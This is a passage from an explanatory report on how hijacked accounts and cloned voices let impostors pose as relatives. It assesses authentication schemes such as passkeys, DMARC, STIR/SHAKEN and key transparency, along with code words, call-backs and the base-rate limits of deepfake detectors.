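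If an audit of 1,000 stolen accounts found no political persuasion, the true share would probably be below 0.3%. Among the 20,225 people in Meta's filing, that would still allow for up to about 60 cases. Leaked files from groups like Team Jorge, or testimony from people who worked there, could settle the question sooner if they showed that stolen accounts are used this way, but finding no mention of it would prove little.

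An audit could also provide the missing data on opinion. If an intruder wrote to some of an owner's contacts but not others, researchers could survey both groups about the issue before telling them about the takeover. The groups might already differ, because the intruder chose whom to write to. The comparison would be most reliable if the intruder was writing to contacts in alphabetical order and the owner recovered the account before the intruder finished.

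## Which authentication schemes stop which kind of impersonation?

No widely used authentication scheme can show Ruth that her brother Daniel wrote a message. Each scheme proves something narrower, such as that a login came from a known device or that an email came from a particular domain. Some make it much harder to steal Daniel's account or forge his address. But a message from someone already inside his account comes from the right server and usually carries the right encryption key, so it passes nearly every check that Ruth's phone or email provider can run.

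### Control of an account

People can type a password, or a six-digit code from a text message or an app, into a fake login page. A program behind the page can enter the code on the real site seconds later, while it still works. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the guidelines the agency finalised in July 2025 (SP 800-63-4), therefore classes passwords, texted codes and app-generated codes as "not phishing-resistant". NIST also no longer accepts logins that the owner approves by comparing two codes and tapping a button. People tap without comparing, sometimes just to end a flood of requests.

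A passkey gives Daniel nothing to type. When he sets one up, his device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for that one website. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays on his device or syncs between his devices. A login then works like this:

1. The site sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. Daniel's browser adds the address of the page he actually has open, and passes both to his device.
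3. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address. If it finds one, it asks for his fingerprint, face or screen lock.
4. The device signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

On a fake page the login fails at step 3 even if the page fools Daniel, because the browser checks the address and he has no passkey for it. If his device did sign a challenge that the attacker had copied from the real site, the signature would cover the fake address and the real site would reject it. The attacker can't reuse an old signature either, because each login has a new challenge.

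NIST requires phishing-resistant logins at the highest of its three assurance levels and requires services to offer them at the middle level. Ordinary users are adopting them too. Meta (2026) reports that more than a billion people have set up a WhatsApp passkey, which lets them log back in without a code. But a passkey protects an account only as well as the weakest alternative the service still accepts, because someone posing as the owner can ask to use that alternative, such as a text message, instead.

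### What a passkey leaves open

A passkey prevents one common way of stealing a session, in which a fake page relays the user's password login to the real site and keeps the session token the site sends back. With a passkey, the relayed login fails, so the fake page gets no token. Malware on the user's computer can still copy the token after a genuine login.

WhatsApp has a similar weakness because it reconnects with a stored key and doesn't ask for a password or code each time. Meta (2023) introduced extra checks that block a connection from an attacker's device while the owner keeps using the account. The checks help against a copied key, but not against a device the owner has approved.

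Notebookcheck's *WhatsApp* describes "ghost pairing", which Germany's BSI warned about in January 2026. The victim gets a message, often from an acquaintance's hijacked account, with a link to a page that asks for their phone number. The attackers use the number to ask WhatsApp to link a device. WhatsApp creates an eight-digit pairing code, and the attackers persuade the victim to confirm the request in the app. A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the account's real owner approves the link.

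Since March, WhatsApp has warned users about linking requests that look suspicious, but not about every request. The app's list of linked devices shows when each one was last active but not when it was added, so Daniel couldn't tell how long a stranger had been reading his messages. WhatsApp disconnects linked devices if the owner doesn't open the app on the main phone for 14 days, but this doesn't protect people who use WhatsApp every day.

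A linked device may also reveal more than the 45 days of Signal messages that the German agencies warned about. According to Signal, that limit applies to media, and the owner can choose to transfer all of their chats to the new device. Since August, the new device can also be a second phone, according to a post on Signal's blog (jlund, 2026, *More linked devices are on the table (and the Android tablet)*). An intruder who got Daniel to scan a code and tap "Transfer" could get his four years of messages with Ruth, provided they were still on his phone.

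NIST recognises that attackers may trick people into using or revealing the codes that attach a new device. It requires services to notify the owner by a separate route whenever someone adds a way to log in. A notice wouldn't prevent the takeover, but it would give the intruder less time. However, the rules apply to US government services, so messaging apps don't have to follow them.

Account recovery is harder to secure, because it has to work for people who have lost their phone and forgotten their password. Meta's support chatbot, for example, sent reset codes to attackers. NIST permits several recovery methods, including a code the owner saved earlier and a repeat of the original identity check. A service may also send a recovery code to a trusted associate the owner has chosen. If Daniel had chosen Ruth, an impostor could contact her from a new number, claim to have lost his phone, and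 ask for the code, and she would think she was helping her brother.

Messaging apps have added some obstacles to account takeover. WhatsApp may ask the user to confirm on the old phone before an account moves to a new one. It also had an optional six-digit PIN that protected an account even if someone else had the texted code. In August it replaced the PIN with a full password, which is longer and harder to guess, but a user can still be tricked into typing it into a fake page.

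### An email domain

In 2005 the Indiana researchers could send an email from a friend's address without access to the friend's account. Three linked standards now make that harder by checking the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on it. But SPF checks a return address that readers rarely see, not the one in the "From" line. With DKIM, the sending server signs the message, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key published by the domain's owner. A forger could pass both checks using their own domain and still show somebody else's address in the "From" line.

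DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy on whether receivers should deliver mail that fails, treat it as spam or reject it.

Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy since February 2024, but even the weakest policy satisfies the requirement. Many domain owners hesitate to adopt a stricter one because forwarding services and mailing lists can make genuine mail fail the checks. The number of domains with a DMARC policy therefore overstates how many are protected against forgery.

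Even the strictest policy protects only the exact domain. An impostor can register a lookalike domain, set up all three standards for it and pass every check. He can also open a free account under Daniel's name, and many phones show the name without the address. If he has access to Daniel's real mailbox, the provider's server sends and signs his message like any other.

### A phone number

Callers could likewise long display almost any number they liked on caller ID. American phone companies now sign calls using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, describes how the company that puts a call on the network attaches a signed record with its own name, the caller's number and a grade. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result to help block or label suspicious calls.

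An A means the company knows the customer and vouches for their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for that right. A C means it can vouch for neither and is only passing the call on.

According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, up from 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), and 33.8% had an A-level attestation. TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use it. Coverage varies with carrier size. TNS, another vendor, found that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

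Signatures work only on internet-based phone networks, so a call loses its signature if it crosses an older network. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* suggests that some companies may route calls through older networks to hide where the calls came from.

The reliability of a grade also depends on the company that gives it. In August 2026, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. The provider that carried the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire also gave them an A, and later paid a $1 million penalty. The grades are still somewhat informative. TransNexus classed 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of calls with a C. The FCC now proposes to write the requirements for each grade into its rules and to end exemptions from signing.

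Perfect signing would make it hard for someone to call Ruth with Daniel's number on her screen, unless they had taken over the number. A thief who had moved it to another SIM card could still get an A grade. Signing also wouldn't stop someone with a clone of Daniel's voice from buying a phone and calling from its own number, and that call could correctly get an A. Calls between WhatsApp or Signal users get no grade because they don't go through the phone network.

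### An encryption key

When Ruth starts a chat with Daniel on Signal or WhatsApp, her app gets his public key from the company's server and uses it to encrypt what she sends. If the server were hacked or its operator dishonest, it could supply an attacker's key instead. The attacker could then read each message, change it and send it on, and the siblings would see nothing unusual. For example, the attacker could add an argument about the water company to Daniel's messages without logging in as Daniel. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, considers this attack very unlikely on Signal, because it would take an insider or someone able to defeat a major cloud provider's security.

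Users can check for such a swap by hand. Each phone computes a long number from the keys it holds for the two people in the chat. Signal calls this a safety number, and WhatsApp's equivalent is a 60-digit security code. If Ruth and Daniel meet and their numbers match, nobody has substituted a key. But almost nobody compared the numbers, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*.

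Key transparency makes the check automatic. The server adds an entry to a log whenever a user's key changes, and it can't remove or alter old entries without detection. Daniel's phone regularly looks up his entry and warns him if the key isn't his, and Ruth's phone can look up the same entry. WhatsApp and Apple announced their versions in 2023, and Signal followed in August 2026.

The log is far too long for a phone to read in full, so each lookup repeatedly halves the part of the log that could contain the entry. A log with a billion entries takes at most 30 steps, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

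A dishonest server might still keep two logs and show Daniel the true one and Ruth the false one. To prevent this, the server must condense the whole log into a short fingerprint, and outside auditors sign only one fingerprint for each version of the log. The server computes a fingerprint of each entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, so any change to an entry changes the final fingerprint.

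Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm, is one of Signal's three auditors, along with Cloudflare and Signal itself. The app requires a signature from each auditor no more than seven days old, so a malicious server could maintain two versions of the log for at most a week before users saw warnings. In Apple's design, phones also exchange fingerprints of the log inside a small share of ordinary messages, so they can detect whether they received different versions.

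All of this establishes which key belongs to an account, but not who is holding the phone. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that the feature "does not prevent impersonation or account compromise". If an intruder registers Daniel's number on another phone, the new key enters the log as an ordinary change. Ruth could then tap "Verify automatically" and see a green tick and the words "Encryption verified" while chatting with the intruder.

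### What would Ruth's phone warn her about?

A takeover may still change something that Ruth's app can detect. Whether she gets a warning depends on the app and on how the intruder got in.

| What happens to Daniel's account | Signal | WhatsApp | iMessage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder re-registers it, or moves the number or address to another account | A notice that the safety number has changed | A notice only if Ruth has turned such notices on | An error, if Ruth had verified Daniel's code before |
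| An intruder links or adds a device | No notice | Normally no notice | An alert if Apple's system doesn't recognise the device and both siblings use Contact Key Verification |
| Daniel gets a new phone | Sometimes the same notice as for an intruder | The same as for an intruder if he has to re-register | Normally nothing |

On Signal, all of a person's devices share the key behind the safety number, so adding a device doesn't change the number. WhatsApp gives each device its own key, and its security code covers all of them. Meta (2021) designed the system so that a person's existing devices authenticate a new one, and contacts need to compare codes again only if the person re-registers the whole account. This spares users constant warnings about new laptops, but it also means that the victim's own phone authenticates a device linked by an intruder.

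WhatsApp doesn't show key changes by default, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists to turn the notices on. hi-tech.ua's *WhatsApp will become more secure* describes Strict Account Settings, a newer option for people at high risk, which turns these notices on and keeps them on.

Apple's feature comes closest to catching an added device. Apple's *If you get an alert from iMessage Contact Key Verification* lists an unrecognised device on the contact's account as one possible cause of an alert. But someone who got a device fully accepted into Daniel's Apple account would probably also receive the key that marks it as trusted, in which case there would be no alert. Harmless faults can cause alerts too. In the Apple forum thread *Contact key verification users getting message*, one user traced an error in the feature to a watch that needed a software update.

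Even a correct notice is weak evidence of a takeover. Suppose Ruth has 100 Signal contacts who each replace their phone every three years, and half of the replacements trigger a notice. She would see about 17 harmless notices a year. Intruders hijacked about one in 300 Google accounts a year in 2012 and 2013. If they re-registered Signal accounts at the same rate, she would see one real warning every three years, or roughly one notice in 50, and most people would stop reading the notices long before a real one arrived.

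If Ruth had marked Daniel's safety number as verified, Signal would make her approve the new one before she could reply, which might prompt her to call him. But she would still receive the intruder's message, and it could persuade her even if she never replied.

Daniel has a better chance of noticing a re-registration himself, because Signal shows a yellow banner on the old phone when the account is no longer active there. Friends in a shared group may notice it too. The Dutch Ministry of Defence advises Signal users to look for anyone who appears twice in the member list, because one entry may be the stolen account and the other the victim's new one.

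### Codes read aloud

Some encrypted calling systems use a much shorter code called a short authentication string. At the start of a call, the two phones agree on a key, and each screen shows a string derived from it, such as a pair of words. Ruth and Daniel read the words to each other. An eavesdropper between them would have to agree on one key with Ruth and another with Daniel, so the two screens would almost certainly show different words.

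A 16-bit string has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so the eavesdropper has one chance in 65,536 of a match. That many values would be far too few if he could keep trying keys until the strings agreed. The protocol prevents this by making one phone commit to its part of the exchange before it sees the other's, like a sealed bid. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a feature that uses such a protocol, devised by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, to let users confirm each other's keys with short codes.

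Comparing the strings over the call itself relies on people recognising each other's voices. An eavesdropper with voice clones could pass on the conversation unchanged except for the words of the string, so that Ruth would hear a clone of Daniel reading out what was on her screen. This is difficult, because the eavesdropper would have to do it live and hide the real words without leaving an odd gap. But the clone would need to last only a second or two, and people are worse at judging short clips. The siblings could make the attack harder by working the words into a joke about their mother instead of reading them out.

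Most impostors don't need to intercept a call between two people. Someone with a clone of Daniel's voice can call Ruth directly, and the authentication strings will match because there is no eavesdropper between them. If Ruth takes the match as proof that she is talking to Daniel, she is worse off than if she had never compared the strings.

### The origin of a file

Content credentials are signed records attached to a photo, video or sound recording. A camera or editing program can record how someone made and edited the file, then sign that record together with a fingerprint of the content. Anyone can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since.

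A recording with accurate credentials can still be fake, because someone could play a voice clone through a loudspeaker and record it on a device that signs its recordings. Missing credentials are weak evidence that a file is fake, because most genuine files have none and many services remove them. Credentials could help protect a broadcaster or a president from impersonation if their office signed every official recording, since the public could learn to distrust unsigned ones. Private voice messages, such as those from a brother, are unlikely to be signed so consistently.

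### Schemes against routes

The table shows how well each scheme protects Ruth from someone impersonating Daniel. "Hinders" means that the scheme stops one version of an attack but not others.

| Scheme | What it proves | Account takeover | Impersonation | Voice clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password and typed code | Someone has the owner's secrets | Hinders | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Passkey | The owner's device approved a login to the real site | Stops fake login pages, hinders takeover overall | Does nothing | Does nothing |
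| SPF, DKIM and strict DMARC | The email came from that domain | Does nothing | Stops exact forgeries of the domain, but not lookalikes | Does nothing |
| STIR/SHAKEN | A phone company vouches for the number | Does nothing | Hinders faked numbers | Hinders only if the caller fakes a number |
| Safety number, compared in person | The phones hold the right keys | Hinders re-registration, does nothing about linked devices | Hinders, because a new account isn't marked as verified | Does nothing |
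| Key transparency | Everyone sees the same key for an account | Does nothing on Signal, hinders on iMessage | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Short authentication string | Nobody sits between the two phones | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Content credentials | Who signed a file, and that it hasn't changed | Does nothing | Does nothing | Hinders, if genuine recordings normally carry them |

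Key transparency and short authentication strings do badly against impersonation through a compromised contact because they were designed to stop interception between two honest people, which they do well. A green tick from either scheme does not verify who is on the other end.

The protections in the takeover column protect Ruth from false messages, but they mostly depend on what Daniel does. She can't see whether he has a passkey or when he last checked his linked devices. She could ask him, though few people check their relatives' account security.

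An app could also mark messages from a device that was linked to her brother Daniel's account only an hour ago. On WhatsApp, each of his devices has its own encrypted connection to Ruth's phone, so the phone can already tell which device sent a message. The marks would reveal something about Daniel's devices to all his contacts, and most would only mean that he had bought a laptop. But they would give Ruth a reason to call him when a stranger's device sends a message from his real account, which is the one case the other checks miss almost entirely.

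## Do code words, call-backs and deepfake detectors work?

A code word or a call to Daniel can expose an impostor using Daniel's real account, because account access alone doesn't give the impostor the code word or Daniel's phone. Both checks can fail, however, and few people have a code word to use. In recent surveys, only 7% to 20% said they had one. Software can detect many cloned voices, but it is less reliable on unfamiliar cloning systems. Because fake calls are rare, most of its alarms would be false.

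### What American agencies advise

The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* advises people not to trust the voice of a caller who claims to be a relative who desperately needs money. They should hang up and call the relative on a number they know is right. If nobody answers, they should call someone else in the family, even if the caller demanded secrecy.

The FBI recommends agreeing on a secret word or phrase with family in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), and repeated this advice a year later in its warning about impersonated officials. For supposed kidnappings, the FBI (2025) recommends having a code word and always trying to reach the loved one before considering payment.

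The FBI still suggests listening closely to a caller's tone and word choice, although it acknowledged in a 2025 warning that a clone and a real voice can sound nearly identical. This is the weakest part of the advice, because people in listening experiments often accepted clones as real.

### How a code word works

A code word is a secret that two people agree on in advance so that one can later prove who he is by saying it. An outsider shouldn't be able to guess it. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* recommends something random but easy to remember that isn't also a password. The title of Dutch bank ABN AMRO's *‘Coffee with mayo and onions’* shows the kind of phrase that would work. If Ruth and Daniel picked a word at random from a list of 2,000 and Ruth allowed only one guess, an impostor would have one chance in 2,000. The name of a childhood pet would be much easier to guess.

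The word also has to stay out of their messages. Starling tells people to share it in person. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, also allows sharing it over an encrypted channel, which is poor advice if the danger is a stolen account. Encryption doesn't stop an intruder with a linked device from reading the siblings' chat and searching it for the word. The Alliance also suggests keeping the word in an encrypted password manager, which is safer because access to the chat doesn't unlock it.

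Ruth has to ask for the code word. If she waits for the caller to offer it, she probably won't notice when he doesn't, since Daniel won't say it on most genuine calls either. She also mustn't reveal it by asking whether it is still "pineapple".

A code word is safest if only the caller ever says it. Otherwise an impostor could phone Daniel in a clone of Ruth's voice, ask him to prove who he is, and then use his answer to fool Ruth. But under this rule, Ruth can't use the word to check who has answered when she calls Daniel. If an intruder has taken over Daniel's number and she says the word first, the intruder will learn it.

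Once either of them has said the word to a possible impostor or typed it into a chat, they need a new one. Starling also recommends changing it from time to time. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the caller is an impostor, because the real Daniel may have forgotten the word, so Ruth should hang up and call Daniel.

Unlike a call-back, a code word lets Ruth check a caller's story without hanging up. In the false kidnapping in Martinez, the caller kept Deborah Del Mastro from hanging up. If she and her daughter had agreed on a code word, she could have asked him to get it from her daughter. He would probably have made an excuse, but that might have made her suspicious.

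### Do families have one, and would they use it?

Most people have not set up a safe word, though many think they should. In CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), a survey of 1,988 people, 74% said they should set one up and 20% said they had. The security company Malwarebytes (2025) found that 10% of 1,300 adults in the US, the UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland had a family safe word. BNZ's *AI scam fears drive shift in New Zealanders' online behaviour* puts the figure at 7%. ABN AMRO reports one in six, but only among "helpers", people who support others.

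These figures are for people who say they have a code word, and probably fewer could use one. Someone who agreed on a word with her children may not have one with her brother, and she or they may have forgotten it. Researchers could ask two relatives separately for the word and compare their answers. To measure its use under stress, they could recruit families who agree to receive a fake call sometime in the next year, then count how many ask for the word.

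Some interviewees find code words natural. In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), many participants had already agreed on words with their families and thought shared knowledge gave strong protection. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people, describes a woman whose family adopted code words after older people she knew received fake emergency calls, including a neighbour who lost $15,000. Code words suit blind users because they don't require seeing anything or recognising a voice.

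Neither study shows what people do during a frightening call. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in the UK, reported by LBC, 8% said they would send whatever money a caller asked for even if the call seemed strange. A code word wouldn't help someone who already has doubts and pays anyway.

### Questions about shared memories

If Ruth and Daniel have no code word, Ruth could ask something only Daniel should know. One participant in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* described avoiding a recent impersonation scam by asking a question about the family. Such questions need no preparation and work well against a stranger who has only a name and a voice.

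Personal questions work much less well against someone who can read the family's messages. For people who feel uncomfortable hanging up, the FTC recommends asking questions such as "What kind of dog do you have?" or where the relative spent last Thanksgiving. Four years of chat would probably contain both answers, and a language model could find them in seconds. The FTC also warns that scammers may have hacked a relative's email.

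Ruth could ask about something that happened in person and that they never wrote about, but she would have to remember what they had left out of thousands of messages. People are also most likely to have mentioned memorable events. If the caller can't say where the family cat is buried, Ruth has good reason for doubt, but the right answer doesn't show that he is Daniel, because an impostor could have found it in the messages.

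### Calling back

The FTC illustrates the call-back with a story about a grandmother, Myra, who gets a call saying that her grandson Jon is under arrest in Mexico and needs $500 for bail. She hangs up and calls Jon, who is on his way to class. The call-back would have worked even against a perfect clone of Jon's voice, because Myra would still have reached Jon himself.

The number for a call-back has to come from somewhere the impostor doesn't control. The FBI recommends confirming a friend's new number or account through a channel that is already confirmed. If Daniel's WhatsApp account may have been taken over, Ruth shouldn't message or call him there to check his new number, because an intruder may be able to answer. If a thief has moved Daniel's phone number to another SIM card, an ordinary call will reach the thief too. Ruth could then call Daniel's office or, in line with the FTC's advice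 to contact another relative, his wife.

Friends Against Scams, a British campaign, recommends calling back from a different phone if possible, because criminals can sometimes keep the line open after the victim thinks the call has ended. The victim then dials the right number but is still talking to the criminals.

| What the impostor has | Code word | Question about a shared memory | Call-back to a known phone number |
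|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice and public facts | Stops him | Stops him if the answer isn't public | Stops him |
| Access to years of messages | Stops him if nobody ever wrote the word down there | Often fails | Stops him |
| Control of Daniel's phone number | Stops him if he calls Ruth, but can't check who answers her call | Stops him if he can't find the answer | Fails |

Call-backs work better against slow persuasion than against urgent fraud, because Ruth has until polling day to ask Daniel about the message. She doesn't have to be suspicious, because if she tells him on the phone that she liked his message about the pipes, he will say he never wrote it.

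But she would need a habit that official advice about money doesn't encourage, such as telling the apparent sender about any message that has changed her mind.

### Can software detect a cloned voice?

Developers train a detector on recordings labelled as real or synthetic until it separates the two groups well. The detector then gives each new recording a score. Someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, and they face the same trade-off between missed fakes and false alarms as a human listener.

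In their listening game, Müller and Choong ran a detector alongside the human players. The detector uses a model that has already learned general patterns of speech, followed by a classifier trained to find fakes. It classified 94.5% of clips correctly, compared with 68.7% for the players. Its advantage was especially large on fakes from commercial services, which fooled the players most often. The detector classified more than 90% of those correctly.

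The detector's accuracy depended on how the fakes were made. It exceeded 99% on four of the ten families of systems, but fell to 84.7% for diffusion models, which build sound up from noise, and 83.7% for systems that generate speech piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. Müller and Choong say the latter kind dominates among open-source systems. Even these figures may overstate the detector's accuracy, because its training data and the game both included public recordings, so it may have been trained on fakes from some of the same systems.

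Detectors can be much less accurate on recordings from a source they weren't trained on. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, Univaso and San Segundo (2025) trained a simple detector on 5,399 real and 5,399 cloned clips, using numbers that summarise the shape of the sound spectrum. It was right 98% of the time on another 1,000 clips from the same collection. On 12 real and 12 fake recordings from elsewhere, it correctly flagged 11 of the fakes but also flagged 11 of the real recordings as fake.

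Univaso and San Segundo attribute the failure to different cloning methods, though some of it could be because the recordings also came from different places. The result shows why a detector's accuracy on familiar fakes is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. But the test was small and the detection method basic, so it doesn't show how far a modern detector's accuracy would fall.

### What a phone line does to a detector

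Phone networks and messaging apps compress speech, which can remove or distort the faint traces detectors look for. Training detectors on compressed audio helps, and Univaso and San Segundo cite a study in which it substantially reduced errors.

They also tested Hive, a commercial detector, on clones of one 66-year-old man's voice. It missed 2 of 12 clones in the microphone recordings and 2 of 8 in those that went through WhatsApp, too few to show whether WhatsApp made a difference. Background chatter had a clearer effect. Hive gave a clone a 97% probability of being fake when the chatter was faint, but only 5% when it was somewhat louder. Distortion from an overly loud signal also hid the clone. Each of these results rests on a single clip, but a call from a busy café would contain this kind of chatter.

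Hive labelled none of the four genuine recordings as fake, even with noise or distortion, but four recordings are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate of a few percent. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear* that rewording what a synthetic voice says can also fool commercial detectors. The two detectors they tested tended to label genuine speech as fake, which would cause many false alarms when most calls are genuine.

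### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is fake. A detector catches 95% of fakes and raises a false alarm on 2% of genuine calls. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are fake and 99,900 are genuine:

correct alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998

share of alarms that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

About 21 of every 22 alarms would therefore be for genuine calls. Genuine calls outnumber fakes 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on genuine calls produces many more alarms than the fakes do. The table shows how much the share of false alarms depends on the base rate, which is how common fakes are before any test.

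| Base rate | Alarms that are right if the detector catches 95% of fakes | Alarms that are right if it catches only 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 call in 1,000 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 call in 100 | 32% | 20% |
| 1 call in 20 | 71% | 57% |

The false-alarm rate is 2% throughout. The right-hand column might apply to a cloning system that is new to the detector. If Müller and Choong's detector correctly classified 94.5% of real calls and 94.5% of fake ones, its false-alarm rate would be 5.5%. If 1 in 1,000 calls were fake, only 1.7% of its alarms would then be correct.

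Blocking every call that set off an alarm would therefore be a mistake, because Ruth's phone would cut off 21 genuine callers for each impostor. But the alarm can still be useful as a prompt to call back. A call that sets it off has a 4.5% chance of being fake, compared with 0.1% for calls overall. If Ruth receives 1,000 calls a year, she would get about 21 alarms, and spending two minutes on each call-back would take her about 42 minutes a year. She would check 95% of fake calls without checking every genuine one.

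This works only if she still calls back after the twentieth false alarm. An alarm is more likely to be right when something else about the call is suspicious. If 1 in 20 urgent requests for money from a supposed relative were fake, an alarm during such a call would be right 71% of the time. A call in Daniel's voice about water bills has no such warning sign, and calls that imitate him are probably far rarer than 1 in 1,000.

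Ruth learns little from the absence of an alarm. In the example, only 5 of the 97,907 calls without an alarm are fake, mainly because fakes were rare to begin with. An impostor with access to the same detector could also keep generating voice messages until one passed.

### Warnings and tests during a call

Phones already warn their owners about some suspected scams. Google's *Our latest scams survey sees changing online security habits* describes Scam Detection, which flags text messages that resemble common frauds such as fake road tolls or gift card scams, and Call Screen, which helps people ignore malicious calls. A filter that looks for typical fraud is unlikely to flag an argument about water pipes.

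People seem to heed spoken scam warnings. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested this by phoning participants, adding a scam warning to some of the calls, and recording whether people hung up or stayed on and pressed 1. Both blind and sighted users heeded the warnings. That makes false alarms more harmful, because people will heed those too. In Malwarebytes' *Tap, Swipe, Scam* (2025), one in five scam victims said they had missed genuine messages or payments because they took them for scams.

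Ruth could also give the caller a challenge-response test, in which she asks for something that is easy for a person but hard for cloning software, such as whispering a sentence, humming a tune or clapping while talking. Software that converts an impostor's voice as he speaks may distort the hum or lose the clap. But the software may get better at these tasks, and Ruth would still have to judge the result by ear. She also can't use the test on a recorded voice message.

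Software could replace the code word. *CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating callers over the audio of the call. If Ruth's and Daniel's phones had exchanged a secret when the siblings last met, they could check it during a call without anyone having to remember a word or ask for it in a panic. A thief who had moved Daniel's number to another SIM card would fail the check because the secret would still be on Daniel's phone, but a thief who had that phone unlocked would pass.

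### Unusual messages from a genuine account

To catch an intruder writing from Daniel's real account, software can build a profile of when Daniel writes, to whom, from which devices, about what and in what style, then flag messages that don't fit. This is harder than catching lateral phishing, where Ho and colleagues' program could look for suspicious links.

The company behind an encrypted app can't read the messages, so a program that examines the text would have to run on Ruth's phone. Her phone has plenty of Daniel's genuine messages for comparison, but people write differently when they are tired, in a hurry or using an AI assistant. If Daniel sends her ten messages a day and the program wrongly flags 1% of them, Ruth would get a false alarm about every ten days. If intruders took over one account in 300 each year, as they did at Google in 2012 and 2013, she would get about 11,000 false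 alarms for each takeover.

A careful imitator would also set off fewer correct alarms. An intruder who can read the siblings' chat has the same examples of Daniel's writing as Ruth's phone, so he can build a similar profile and have a language model rewrite the message until it matches. He can send it at Daniel's usual hour and keep it to Daniel's usual length.

He can't disguise the subject so easily, because he has to mention the water company to change Ruth's mind about it. If Daniel has never written about local politics, the program could flag the message for its topic alone. But in the weeks before the vote, many people in town will write about the water company for the first time, and the real Daniel may be one of them.

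## Can trust between people who know each other survive cheap impersonation?

Ruth's trust in Daniel will probably survive, because she can usually reach him another way and ask whether a message is his. Her trust in the accounts and phone lines he uses is more fragile. Some writers expect fakes to make people doubt genuine messages too. Others think people will adapt, as they did to forged letters and retouched photographs. A third group wants people to stop relying on familiar voices and faces and use channels that can verify who is speaking. Most of this debate is about recordings of public figures, so it applies only partly to siblings like Ruth and Daniel.

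### Doubting what is genuine

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings are an "epistemic backstop" that helps keep people honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie, as when Richard Nixon was recorded in the White House ordering the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry. More often, people are careful to tell the truth about public events because somebody may have recorded what happened.

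Fakes could weaken the backstop without fooling anyone. Rini imagines a series of public disputes in which a politician calls an incriminating tape a fake and nobody can establish whether it is. After enough of these, people would treat a recording like someone's word, trusting it only as far as the reputation of whoever produced it allows. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named one consequence the "liar's dividend" in 2019. As the public learns how convincing fakes can be, some wrongdoers will escape blame by dismissing real evidence as fake.

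One objection is that people have been faking photographs for well over a century without any such collapse. Rini's main reply is that people could check photographs against video, but they have nothing comparable to check video against. When an odd picture of Joe Biden apparently nibbling his wife's finger circulated in 2019, for example, a journalist looked for video of the same moment. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," Rini says in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she isn't sure there is another ledge below.

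Ruth can also check a message by phoning her brother Daniel, while someone watching a tape of a president can't phone the president. Rini also limits the argument to public events, since few people expect anyone to record what they say at home. But siblings who write to each other keep a record too. If Daniel sends Ruth something cruel late one night, she can show it to him the next day. Once everyone has heard of stolen accounts, he can say that an intruder wrote it. A phone call can expose a real impostor, but it won't show Ruth that Daniel is lying about one.

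### Does crying fake work?

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea for politicians in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. They read about it, though in two of the experiments some watched a video instead. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake, while a control group saw no response. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

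The false denials worked against written reports. In the two experiments that also used video, denials of written reports raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations. In the earlier one, in February 2021, about 44% of the control group said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. The denials mostly failed against video, although the version that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections.

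These results support only part of the case for erosion. Calling a story fake worked better than apologising, but the researchers found only that it was "at least as effective" as a simple denial. Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes, so fakes may add little to the dividend. The false claims didn't generally reduce trust in the media. They also didn't consistently make people doubt the scandal, so some participants may have backed the politician while still believing the story.

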